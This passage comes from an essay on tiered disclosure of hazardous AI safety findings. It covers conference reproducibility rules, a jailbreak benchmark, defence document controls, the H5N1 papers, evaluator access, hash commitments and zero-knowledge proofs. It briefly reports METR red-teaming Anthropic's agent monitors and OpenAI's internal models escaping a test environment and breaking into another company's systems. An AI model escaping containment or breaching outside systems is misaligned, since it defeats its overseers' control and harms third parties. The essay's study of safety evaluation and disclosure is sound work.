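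*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a leading machine-learning conference that would make authors weaken their claims. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, the materials needed to check it, and the tier of access they are requesting. The default is public release. If public release would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven people examines the materials and publishes a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether they support the claim. The panel can also decide that the materials are not sensitive enough to withhold.

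If the authors cannot show the materials even to the panel, the claim may stay in the paper only as background, and they cannot use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Unlike a distribution statement, this rule gives authors a reason not to exaggerate how sensitive their work is. However, a pilot of the proposal would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time each, and companies could still publish whatever they liked on their own websites.

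*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) asks for written reasons and a date. Its disclosure ladder has four levels: public release (L0), public release with redactions (L1), access for vetted outsiders (L2) and delayed release (L3). At L3, researchers announce that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or someone has found a defence. The ladder therefore mixes who may read a finding with when they may read it. A developer might reasonably want both L2 and L3 for the same file, giving a few outsiders access now and everyone access later.

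A committee decides each restriction. At a minimum, it consists of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for claims about reducing catastrophic risk. The members have to record:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
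- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would be enough
- which level of the ladder applies
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again

A missing entry gives the committee a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public log entry that gives the level, the review date and the kinds of material withheld, and outsiders can appeal. A distribution statement also records a reason and a date, but the reason is a category from a list and the date is in the past. Navaie tested the scoring rubric for his wider code on eight published papers, but that test does not show how well such a committee would work.

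MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives the public only summary results from its jailbreak tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight systems with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The tests used 24 basic prompts in each of eleven hazard categories, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. On average, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from about 11% to 19%. The public can see each system's overall grade and the results for each hazard averaged across all the systems, but not which system did worst on weapons. MLCommons keeps the full evidence, including the attack prompts, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

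The MLCommons consortium treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the expected harm. Unlike the other schemes, it will not publish a system's result for a single hazard until it can give margins of error, because a result this sensitive should at least be accurate. It withheld these results for all eleven categories because it could not yet calculate the margins, partly because its automated judge makes too many mistakes. The drawback is that a hospital choosing between two systems cannot learn which one gives more help with poisons.

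The table compares these schemes with the defence labels.

| Scheme | Who reads what | Who decides | Is a review date set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution statements A to F | A whole document goes to the public (A), to named groups of officials and contractors (B to E), or to nobody without an order (F) | The controlling office | Every five years for F; none for B to E |
| Frontier Model Forum | Public: outline and main findings. Trusted networks: full threat model and detailed methods. Private: vulnerabilities and datasets | Nobody named, so in practice the developer or evaluator | Only for vulnerabilities, after a fix or a preset time |
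| STREAM | Public: the report. Independent body: sensitive details left out of it | The developer, with a statement from the independent body | No |
| NeurIPS proposal | Public: most materials. Panel: dangerous materials. Nobody outside: materials too dangerous for the panel | Authors request a tier; reviewers and the panel check it | No |
| Disclosure ladder | Public: full or redacted materials. Vetted outsiders: sensitive materials. Nobody yet: delayed materials | A committee with at least one outsider | Yes, a date or condition for every restriction |
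| MLCommons | Public: overall grades and pooled hazard results. Auditors and trusted researchers: all the evidence | MLCommons, after consulting members and outside experts | The whole policy, at the next version |

The defence labels define permitted readers most precisely. A librarian can check whether someone works for a federal agency or holds a defence contract, but "trusted networks" could mean almost anyone the developer chooses, and someone still has to vet them. The AI schemes are better at dividing the material into parts.

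The schemes also start from different defaults. The industry tiers require confidence before wider release, while the NeurIPS proposal requires authors to justify anything less than public release. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also recommends maximum transparency by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, attack methods and test questions that could leak into training data.

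Tier 2, the middle tier, may be the hardest to use. NTI and its partner bring together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States in an invitation-only network with an unpublished membership list. Even there, members may discuss only information that is already public, and they may not share exact prompts, jailbreaks, laboratory protocols or the weaknesses of particular models. A network that crosses rival jurisdictions may be able to handle little more than Tier 1 material, which leaves Tier 2 for smaller groups.

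### A worked example

Return to the invented uplift study, in which novices with the model got 58% of the steps right and those with a search engine got 31%. Suppose that the company recruited 60 people, 30 for each group, and that the model was unreleased and had its safeguards turned off. The company could sort the study into the industry body's tiers like this:

| Part | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
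| Research question | 1 | Nobody can interpret the study without it, and the company can leave out the name of the procedure |
| Participant profile | 1 | It shows whether the participants resemble the people the company is worried about, and it gives those people nothing |
| Score | 1 for group averages; 2 for each step | The averages show how serious the problem is, but the step scores show where the model helps most |
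| Threat model | 2, with a short public summary | The full version is partly a plan of attack |
| Task set and marking scheme | 3, with one redacted example in public | The marking scheme lists the mistakes that beginners make and how to avoid them |
| Elicitation method | 2, with a public outline; 3 for any working jailbreak | Other testers need the details, but an attacker could reuse them |
| Harmful transcripts | 3 | They may amount to instructions, and readers can understand the result without them |

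The public score should come with its uncertainty. Suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

√(20²/30 + 20²/30) ≈ 5.2 points

The company can report an uplift of 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 37. Publishing the interval adds almost no hazard, and a regulator can see from it that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

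These details matter even more if the result is negative. Suppose the groups had scored 35% and 31%, and the company wanted to announce that it had found no significant uplift. The interval would run from about −6 to +14 points, and a study of this size would miss a true uplift of 8 points about two times in three. Anyone who knows the number of participants and the spread of their scores can work this out, so a company making an inability claim has no good reason to keep either figure private.

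The participant profile should also cover the participants' experience with AI. People who have run uplift studies told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect, and that performance depends heavily on their skill with it. The company should therefore publish how much training participants received, whether the safeguards were on and which tools were available. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or novices who did not know they could upload photographs of their experiments.

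For the threat model, the public summary might say that the company is worried about small groups with an undergraduate knowledge of biology and a modest budget. STREAM calls for about this much detail: the type of actor, the type of weapon and the AI capabilities that would help. The specific pathogen, the order of the steps and the reasons earlier attackers failed belong in Tier 2 or, for the most severe threats, Tier 3.

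Some Tier 3 parts should go to different readers than others. The engineers who build the model's safeguards need the harmful transcripts but not the participants' names. A government institute that wants to repeat the study needs the task set and the marking scheme, but probably not most of the transcripts.

If an outside evaluator runs the study, it may need to withhold the marking scheme even from the developer. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, does not give developers the solutions to its private tests. It also withholds some tasks entirely and reports only overall statistics so that developers cannot tune their models to particular questions. The evaluator should still tell the developer about any vulnerability it finds, because only the developer can fix it. As with statements B and D, the lists of readers for the marking scheme and the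 vulnerability overlap, but neither contains the other.

The sorting would change if the model were already on sale with the same weakness. The company might then withhold the score until it had improved the safeguards, but tell the relevant government agency immediately. The research question and the participant profile could still be public, though readers might guess from the missing score that it was bad.

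The result is a public report with two annexes, much as the Department of Defense already recommends. Writing the three as separate files from the start is safer than redacting one long document later, when somebody in a hurry may miss a passage.

### Sorting by topic instead of content

A busy company may prefer a simpler rule, such as keeping everything about biology private. This repeats the mistake of the critical technologies lists.

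Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical paper on weapons of mass destruction whose three claims belong in three different tiers. The first is that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts, which the panel would check in confidence. The second is that training raised the model's refusal rate for harmful requests on a public test from 71% to 94%, which its authors could publish in full. The third is that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation in incidents. Its authors cannot share the evidence for this claim, so it can serve only as background. A rule based on topic would have withheld the public test results along with the private prompts.

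One part of the industry tiers comes close to the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum says that the detailed methods of uplift studies, as a class, should stay within trusted networks or be private. Read strictly, this would keep the public from learning how the company stopped the search-engine group from using a chatbot at home. That detail is harmless, and readers need it to judge the result.

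SecureBio instead decides what to withhold based on content. It withholds biological material that appears in a reference set of requests that models should refuse, or that it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It also states whether its redactions affect the conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot use redactions to hide bad results.

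Rules based on topic can also be too loose. A paper about getting better answers to chemistry homework seems harmless, but its prompting technique might work equally well on a request for a nerve agent.

A topic rule has some merit when the possible harm is extreme. Maple and colleagues do not expect ever to publish individual systems' results on indiscriminate weapons, because specialist knowledge is one of the main barriers to making such weapons. But they considered what a reader could do with the results, and did not extend this rule to every alarming subject. They expect to publish individual systems' results on child sexual exploitation once those are accurate enough, because child-safety experts told them the results would be valuable to organisations that respond to the problem.

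### Safe parts that become hazardous together

Judging each part separately can also fail, because readers can combine the parts they are given. US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if putting them together reveals a sensitive connection that none reveals alone. The bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment was sensitive for a similar reason, although anyone could read the publications it listed.

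Suppose that the public report on the invented uplift study names virology as the scientific domain and describes a procedure with 14 steps. A conference talk mentions that the model helped most with step 9. An advertisement for expert markers lists experience with one particular technique. Each of these disclosures is harmless on its own, but a reader with some training might combine them to work out which procedure the company tested and where the model most helps a beginner.

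Pooled results have a more mathematical version of the same problem. Suppose a benchmark reports that eight systems gave unsafe answers about weapons 20% of the time on average. A later edition adds one system, changes nothing else, and reports an average of 24%. Anyone can now calculate the new system's rate:

9 × 24% − 8 × 20% = 56%

The publisher has revealed the exact figure it meant to hide. It could prevent this by changing several systems at once or by rounding the averages heavily. If it rounded them to the nearest 5 percentage points, the two editions would report 20% and 25%, and the new system's rate could be anywhere from 22.5% to 100%.

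ISED advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from attack-related information before sharing it. A developer could do this by keeping one list of everything it has released about a study, including talks and job advertisements, and checking each new item against the whole list. It could also ask an expert who has seen only the public parts to reconstruct the rest. The developer should repeat the exercise for each group of readers, since someone in a trusted network has both the public report and the annex.

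This reasoning can justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might reveal something dangerous when combined with others. Anyone who objects to a release on these grounds should have to name the other facts and explain what a reader could learn by combining them. If they can't, the part should stay in the tier that its own content justifies.

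## Vetting the restricted readers and getting the report to them

A developer that has split a study into a public report and a restricted annex still has to decide who may read the annex, verify their identities, and get it to them. The Department of Defense has had a procedure for this since the mid-1980s that involves much more than reading the label on the cover.

### How a contractor gets a restricted report

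A hypothetical twelve-person antenna design company in Ohio has a small research contract with the Navy and wants to read an Army report on radio interference. The report contains export-controlled data and carries Statement E, so only Defense Department staff can get it without asking permission.

The company first needs a certificate from the Joint Certification Program, which the United States and Canada run together. The programme covers unclassified military technical data that nobody may export without permission. The company applies on DD Form 2345, where it names an employee to receive the data, who must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and promises to obey export law and keep the data from outsiders. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *United States / Canada Joint Certification Program*, it must also register as a government supplier, assess its own cybersecurity and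 prove that its premises exist. The agency added the premises check after finding irregularities among applicants. A certificate lasts five years.

The company also has to state its business purpose in enough detail for officials to judge later requests against it. If the purpose were "designing antennas for naval radios", officials could tell that a report on torpedo engines was unrelated to the company's business, whereas "defence work" would be too vague. Besides government contracts, the Department of Defense's *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data and Technology From Public Disclosure* (2016), a proposed revision of the rules, allows purposes such as selling commercial products and doing scientific research in a professional capacity.

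Next, the company registers with DTIC, the department's report repository, because the certificate alone doesn't let it order documents. DTIC's *Contractor Employees*, the instructions in use in 2018, required an active government contract or grant, a government official to approve the application, and a smart card or digital certificate. A company without a contract needed a defence office to sponsor it as a potential contractor.

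The company can then ask for the report. Because the company is outside the audience for Statement E, DTIC forwards the request to the office that controls the document. An official there uses DTIC's *Request for Release of Limited Document* (2010) to approve the release or give a reason for refusing. The official can also change the distribution statement on the same form, so one reader's request can open the document to everyone.

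The 2016 proposal lists three grounds for refusing to give a certified company export-controlled data. The first is that the department has suspended the company's certificate. The second is that the request doesn't match the company's stated purpose, in which case the office should ask for an explanation. The third applies only if the company wants the data for something other than a government contract. The office must then refuse if release might jeopardise an important American military advantage. Companies can appeal a refusal.

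### Waiting times and the quality of the checks

Certification used to be cheap. In 2016 about 24,000 US companies held certificates, and the programme cost the government $571,876 a year, or roughly $24 per company. The Department of Defense's 2019 *Supporting Statement* justifying the form estimated 8,000 forms a year, each taking one hour to process. These estimates don't show how many applicants the programme turned away.

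The checks were also weak. Applicants certified their own eligibility, and the Department of Defense inspector general's *Audit of Access Controls in the Defense Logistics Agency* (2019) found that the certification office had approved companies without requiring a detailed and specific reason for access. Nobody had trained the staff to ask for one. Unauthorised contractors could therefore view and download military technical data and share it with others. A vague reason also weakens the later steps, because the controlling office has nothing to compare a request with.

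The agency has since tightened the requirements, and the wait has grown. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Apply for certification in the Joint Certification Program* sets a target of five business days for answering an application. The Defense Logistics Agency's older guide, *Joint Certification Program (JCP)*, told companies to apply for renewal 60 days before their certification expired. The agency now tells them to apply at least 120 days ahead and warns that processing is taking longer than usual. It attributes the delays to "increased operational demands", so stricter checks may be only part of the reason.

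The request for the document can take longer still. In 2016, according to DTIC's *Forms FAQs*, the controlling office had 180 days to answer. If it didn't, DTIC cancelled the request and the company had to submit it again. Not answering therefore had the same effect as refusing, the opposite of the 30-day default for Statement F.

If the antenna company waited 120 days for its certificate and the Army took all 180 days, the report would arrive after 300 days. The two figures come from ten years apart, and some offices answer much faster, but a similar wait would make a middle tier pointless for many AI findings. If outsiders could reproduce a result in two months, it might have been public for eight months before the vetted reader received it.

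### Freedom-of-information requests

A reader whom the controlling office turns away could file a freedom-of-information request for the export-controlled technical data. The rule in force, the eCFR's *§ 250.4 Policy*, lets officials deny that request by citing the withholding power that Congress granted in 1983. If a document about a weapon's cost or performance contains controlled data, officials must remove the data and release the rest.

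Without this exemption, one successful public records request could undo the vetting of 24,000 companies. A private AI developer doesn't have to answer such requests, but a federal agency that receives its report does. The agency could probably withhold confidential business information, but some dangerous findings may not qualify as commercially confidential.

### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011 the US government needed a way to deliver restricted biology research and had almost nothing to build on. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both groups had US government funding and had already submitted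 their papers, Fouchier to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*.

Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, whether the journals should publish. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over the papers. In December 2011, the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said it did not mean to keep those details from people with a legitimate need for them.

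The journal editors were willing to consider redacted papers only if the government found a way to give the full details to the scientists who track and study influenza, and no system for doing so existed. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes how the government then began looking for a secure way to share the details with people who had suitable credentials and affiliations. When the board asked about progress in March 2012, officials said they were still looking.

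Sharing the details was difficult partly because many of the intended readers worked abroad, in countries where the virus circulated. Someone would have had to vet laboratories and health ministries around the world and keep the list current. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

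The law made restricted distribution harder. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributed many of the open questions to "legal issues" without naming any laws, but it is fairly clear how export and information law would have interfered. Export rules generally exempt research that scientists publish openly. If the authors held back their methods, they could lose that exemption and might need a licence to send the methods to a flu laboratory abroad. Sharing the details with a hundred vetted scientists could be legally harder than sharing them with everyone. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted that export controls in various countries might still affect even open publication.

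Freedom of information law created a different problem, because any federal agency that kept the full papers would have had to respond to public requests for them. The Defense Department's exemption covers only military and space data that the department itself holds, so a health agency would have needed other grounds for refusing. Classifying the papers would have blocked the requests but also shut out most of the foreign scientists the board wanted to reach.

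Meanwhile, opinion outside the United States was turning against redaction. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. On 29 and 30 March the members met in closed session, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They also voted, 12 to 6, to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

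The majority now thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They had heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding health information, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also expected the benefits to come slowly, because existing surveillance could not detect a newly transmissible virus before it spread. Too much attention to the laboratory's findings might even distract the people watching for changes in nature. In a leaked letter, one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, also charged that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB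 wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from the missing delivery system. The board said that new information had changed how it weighed the risks and benefits. That probably explains the vote on Kawaoka's paper, since even the members who voted against Fouchier's paper supported it. The vote on Fouchier's paper was closer. Members could not choose to give the details only to health officials, so anyone who thought those officials needed them had to vote for publication. If three of the twelve who voted for publication had preferred a restricted release, the vote would have been tied.

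Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give selected people access to sensitive research. The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. In November 2012 the board still described the choice as a "binary" one between open publication and heavy restriction such as classification.

An AI developer can avoid the same problem by arranging delivery before it redacts anything. By then, it should know who the readers are, have their signed agreement to the terms, and have tested the delivery system. If it can't do this, putting a report in the middle tier in practice means withholding it.

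### What AI evaluators receive

AI developers already give some outsiders access to their models, mainly organisations that test for dangerous capabilities. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed what these evaluators get. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, and propose three access levels.

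| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internals and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

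The information can include the developer's internal test results, safeguards and training data, so an evaluator might read a restricted capability finding there. Knowing what the developer tested also lets the evaluator look for what it missed.

In practice, evaluators often got only black-box access, days instead of weeks for testing, and limited information that they frequently could not verify. The UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluators had more than 20 business days. Evaluators with only a few days may have no time to fix a faulty test and run it again, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

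Developers have two main reasons for caution: security and staff time. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and study its safeguards will learn how to get around them, and could leak or misuse what it learns. Evaluators can even infer a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities. An evaluator that works for several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Giving evaluators access takes staff time because someone has to set up the accounts, agree the contract and answer questions.

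Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements, supervised reading rooms and a single staff member who handles the auditors. They add that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies often invite evaluators when no law requires it. This last point is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing thinks such testing is worthwhile but may not think the same of white-box access.

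### Bringing the reader to the report

A developer can also bring the evaluator into its offices instead of sending anything out. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the access to systems and staff.

In March 2026 one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not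 query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These visits show that embedding evaluators is feasible, but that working on site does not guarantee them access to everything that matters. The September 2026 paper therefore recommends that the developer give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

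When evaluators work on site, the company can supervise them and limit what they take away, which makes some kinds of leak less likely. But they may also overhear or see things unrelated to their task, which makes other leaks more likely. The paper suggests keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work and barring them by contract from certain jobs for a period afterwards.

How much to tell the public is a separate decision. The developer and evaluator could disclose nothing, only that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Disclosing only that the review took place may be worse than disclosing nothing, because it can reassure people without telling them whether the evaluators found a problem. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The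 evaluator would keep editorial control and, as SecureBio does, say whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

Embedding works best for readers who need to check a finding and does much less for those who need to use it. If a model discovers a new way to attack water utilities, the utilities' engineers need the details where they work, and there are far too many of them to visit the developer. The flu laboratories in the H5N1 case also needed the details on site.

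### Who is left out

The defence programme excludes companies based outside the United States and Canada. A foreign graduate student at an American university can't receive export-controlled data under the university's certificate unless they are a permanent resident or the office that supplied the data gives permission. Academic research counts as a valid purpose, and individuals can apply. But a researcher working alone would have to register as a government supplier and complete a cybersecurity assessment, and would then need a contract or sponsor to use DTIC.

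Nationality seems to matter less in AI, since a British government institute tested an American company's model. The main barrier is that developers choose their evaluators. A researcher without an invitation has to wait for the commercial version, when it is too late to influence the release. That version's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do, and its usage limits may prevent the researcher from running enough trials for a reliable result.

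Developers have stronger objections to unfamiliar applicants than to established evaluators. A company that has worked with METR knows something about how it handles secrets but has no such experience with a stranger, and every extra reader could leak the report. Staff time is also a constraint if hundreds of people apply. Neither objection justifies excluding a qualified critic because the findings might embarrass the company, but a developer that picks its own reviewers can exclude that critic without giving a reason.

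Technical tools could help when a developer doesn't trust a researcher enough to invite them. Under structured access, the researcher runs certain tests through a controlled interface without getting a copy of the model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can allow deeper tests while keeping the model and the researcher's questions private. Enclaves still need to become more efficient for large computations, and they require all the parties to be online at the same time.

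The defence procedure also separates checking the reader from deciding on the request, which is worth copying. A shared body could check a researcher's identity, institution and security once, and every developer could accept the result. The developer would still decide whether that person needed a particular annex, and would record a reason if it refused. This would spare a small university group from being vetted separately by each company. The body would need to ask for a specific purpose from the start, which the Defense Logistics Agency's staff did not do, and to answer within days. It would also have to accept applicants from many countries, or it would exclude the kinds of readers that the H5N1 board was trying to reach.

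## Publishing a version that others can check

Most people will see only the public version of a finding, however well the developer vets the readers of the restricted one. They may read that a model raised novices' scores from 31% to 58%, but they can't tell whether the developer marked the novices' plans fairly or left out a second study that went badly. The developer can help them check its claims by explaining every cut or asking an outsider to vouch for the full report. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, which lets readers confirm on its release that the text hasn't changed. For a few kinds of claim, it can prove the result mathematically without revealing it.

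### Redaction with reasons

A redacted report is the full report with the dangerous passages removed. The author finishes the full version before cutting anything and keeps it unchanged. The author then replaces each cut passage with a note explaining what was removed and why. In the uplift study, one note might read, "Marking scheme, four pages, withheld because it lists beginners' mistakes and how to correct them." The Freedom of Information Act similarly requires US agencies to show how much they deleted and which legal exemption they relied on. The author also has to delete the words from the file, because text covered by a black box can often still be copied.

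These notes let a reader dispute one cut without disputing all of them. For example, a reader might accept the reason for withholding the marking scheme but ask why the number of participants is missing too. The author should also state whether each cut affects the conclusions, as SecureBio does.

Readers can find some errors in the published pages, such as a miscalculated confidence interval, but they can't judge the quality of the missing ones. If the marking scheme gave credit for steps that don't work, nobody outside the company would find out.

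### A statement from an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can read those pages and tell the public whether they support the claim. STREAM and the NeurIPS proposal both use reviewers' statements in place of sensitive details. The developer gives the reviewer the full report and its supporting files. The reviewer repeats whatever work is practical, then publishes a signed statement that the developer can edit only to remove hazardous details.

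A useful statement from a reviewer lists what they received, what they asked for and did not get, who paid them, what they checked, and what they took on trust. Saying only that they "read the report and agree with it" is not worth much. In the uplift study, the reviewer could re-mark 20 of the plans without knowing which group wrote them and recalculate the averages. They would probably have to take the company's word that nobody in the search-engine group used a chatbot at home. Limits like this can be serious. For example, a reader who didn't know that the METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved would put too much weight on their conclusions.

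### Hash commitments

Publishing a hash commitment lets readers check later that the developer hasn't changed its report. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

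The developer commits to a report in four steps:

1. It finishes the file and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It computes the fingerprint and publishes it, with a date, somewhere it can't alter later.
3. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of that file and compare it with the one published earlier.

The random string stops readers from guessing the contents. If the file contained only a score in whole percentage points, a reader could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

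Scientists used a cruder version long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The commitment was weak because he could have looked for a different sentence with the same letters.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. The report could still be false, and the company might never release it. The company could also commit to ten reports and reveal only the one that turned out well. To rule this out, it should register one commitment per study before the study starts, covering the test questions and the score that would count as dangerous. An outside reviewer could keep a copy of the final report in case the company later refuses to publish it.

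### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. A program reads two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that somebody ran this program on some pair of numbers and got 5. A reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

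The same tools work for much longer programs. The author writes a public program that tests the secret, then runs it on the secret. Software turns every step of the run into a mathematical relationship and produces a short proof that all the steps followed the rules. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret. A verification key ties the proof to one exact program, so the author can't quietly substitute an easier test.

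### Google's hidden circuits

On 31 March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a result it did not want to publish. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and much internet traffic. A user signs a message with a private key, and others check the signature with a matching public key. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. Nobody has built one that large, and how soon somebody might depends partly on how much computing the attack needs.

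*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gave the resources needed for two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer) and 90 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation that largely determines the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either version, roughly a twentieth of the earlier estimate. If the machine had done the first half of the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

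Google published these totals but withheld the circuits, which are the exact sequences of operations. It reasoned that the circuits could help attackers, whereas defenders mainly needed the totals, because anyone who overestimates the resources an attack requires may put off replacing vulnerable systems. Publishing the totals without evidence would also have been risky, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and an unsupported claim that someone could soon break them might itself cause a panic. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that Google had talked to the US government before publishing, and urged other research teams to follow its example.

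The plan was a compromise. Craig Gidney, who had found the more efficient method a year earlier, had intended to publish it as he had published similar work, but he recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that this time he met objections. He thought a machine capable of the attack was unlikely to exist within a few years but put the chance above 10%, high enough to worry anyone responsible for security. The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he had never before seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way.

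The proof covers one step of the attack, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. An ordinary computer can simulate this step, so Google wrote a public program that did the following:

1. It read a secret circuit and published the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint.
2. It generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that Google could not pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and counted the qubits and gates.
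4. It stopped with an error if any answer was wrong or any count exceeded the stated limit.

The proof shows that this program finished without an error. For the version with fewer qubits, the limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A reader can work out the rest of the attack from the paper's formulas. The attack repeats point addition 28 times, and each repetition needs another 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up values in a table:

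28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates

The lookups also need 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. Both totals are within the limits Google announced. The proof doesn't cover the estimates of physical qubits and minutes, because they depend on assumptions about future hardware that readers have to judge for themselves.

The tests don't show that the circuit is always right. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰, so nobody could pass by luck. But a circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. Its author could keep changing some irrelevant detail, which produces a new set of test inputs each time, until the circuit passed. This would matter for a claim that something never fails, but it doesn't matter much for Google's claim, because Shor's algorithm still works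 if a small share of the answers are wrong.

The fingerprints also caused some confusion, because a later version of the paper gives different ones for the same circuits. Google had switched to computing them from the circuit files instead of the data its program loaded. Readers can still check the old fingerprints with an archived copy of the code. A developer that makes a hash commitment should state exactly which file it hashed, or a change like this will look as if the developer has swapped the file.

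### The forged proof

Two days after the announcement, the quantum security consultant Marin Ivezic told a mailing list on new cryptographic standards that Google's proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. His view, posted in the thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, was reasonable at the time. On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat Google on every measure.

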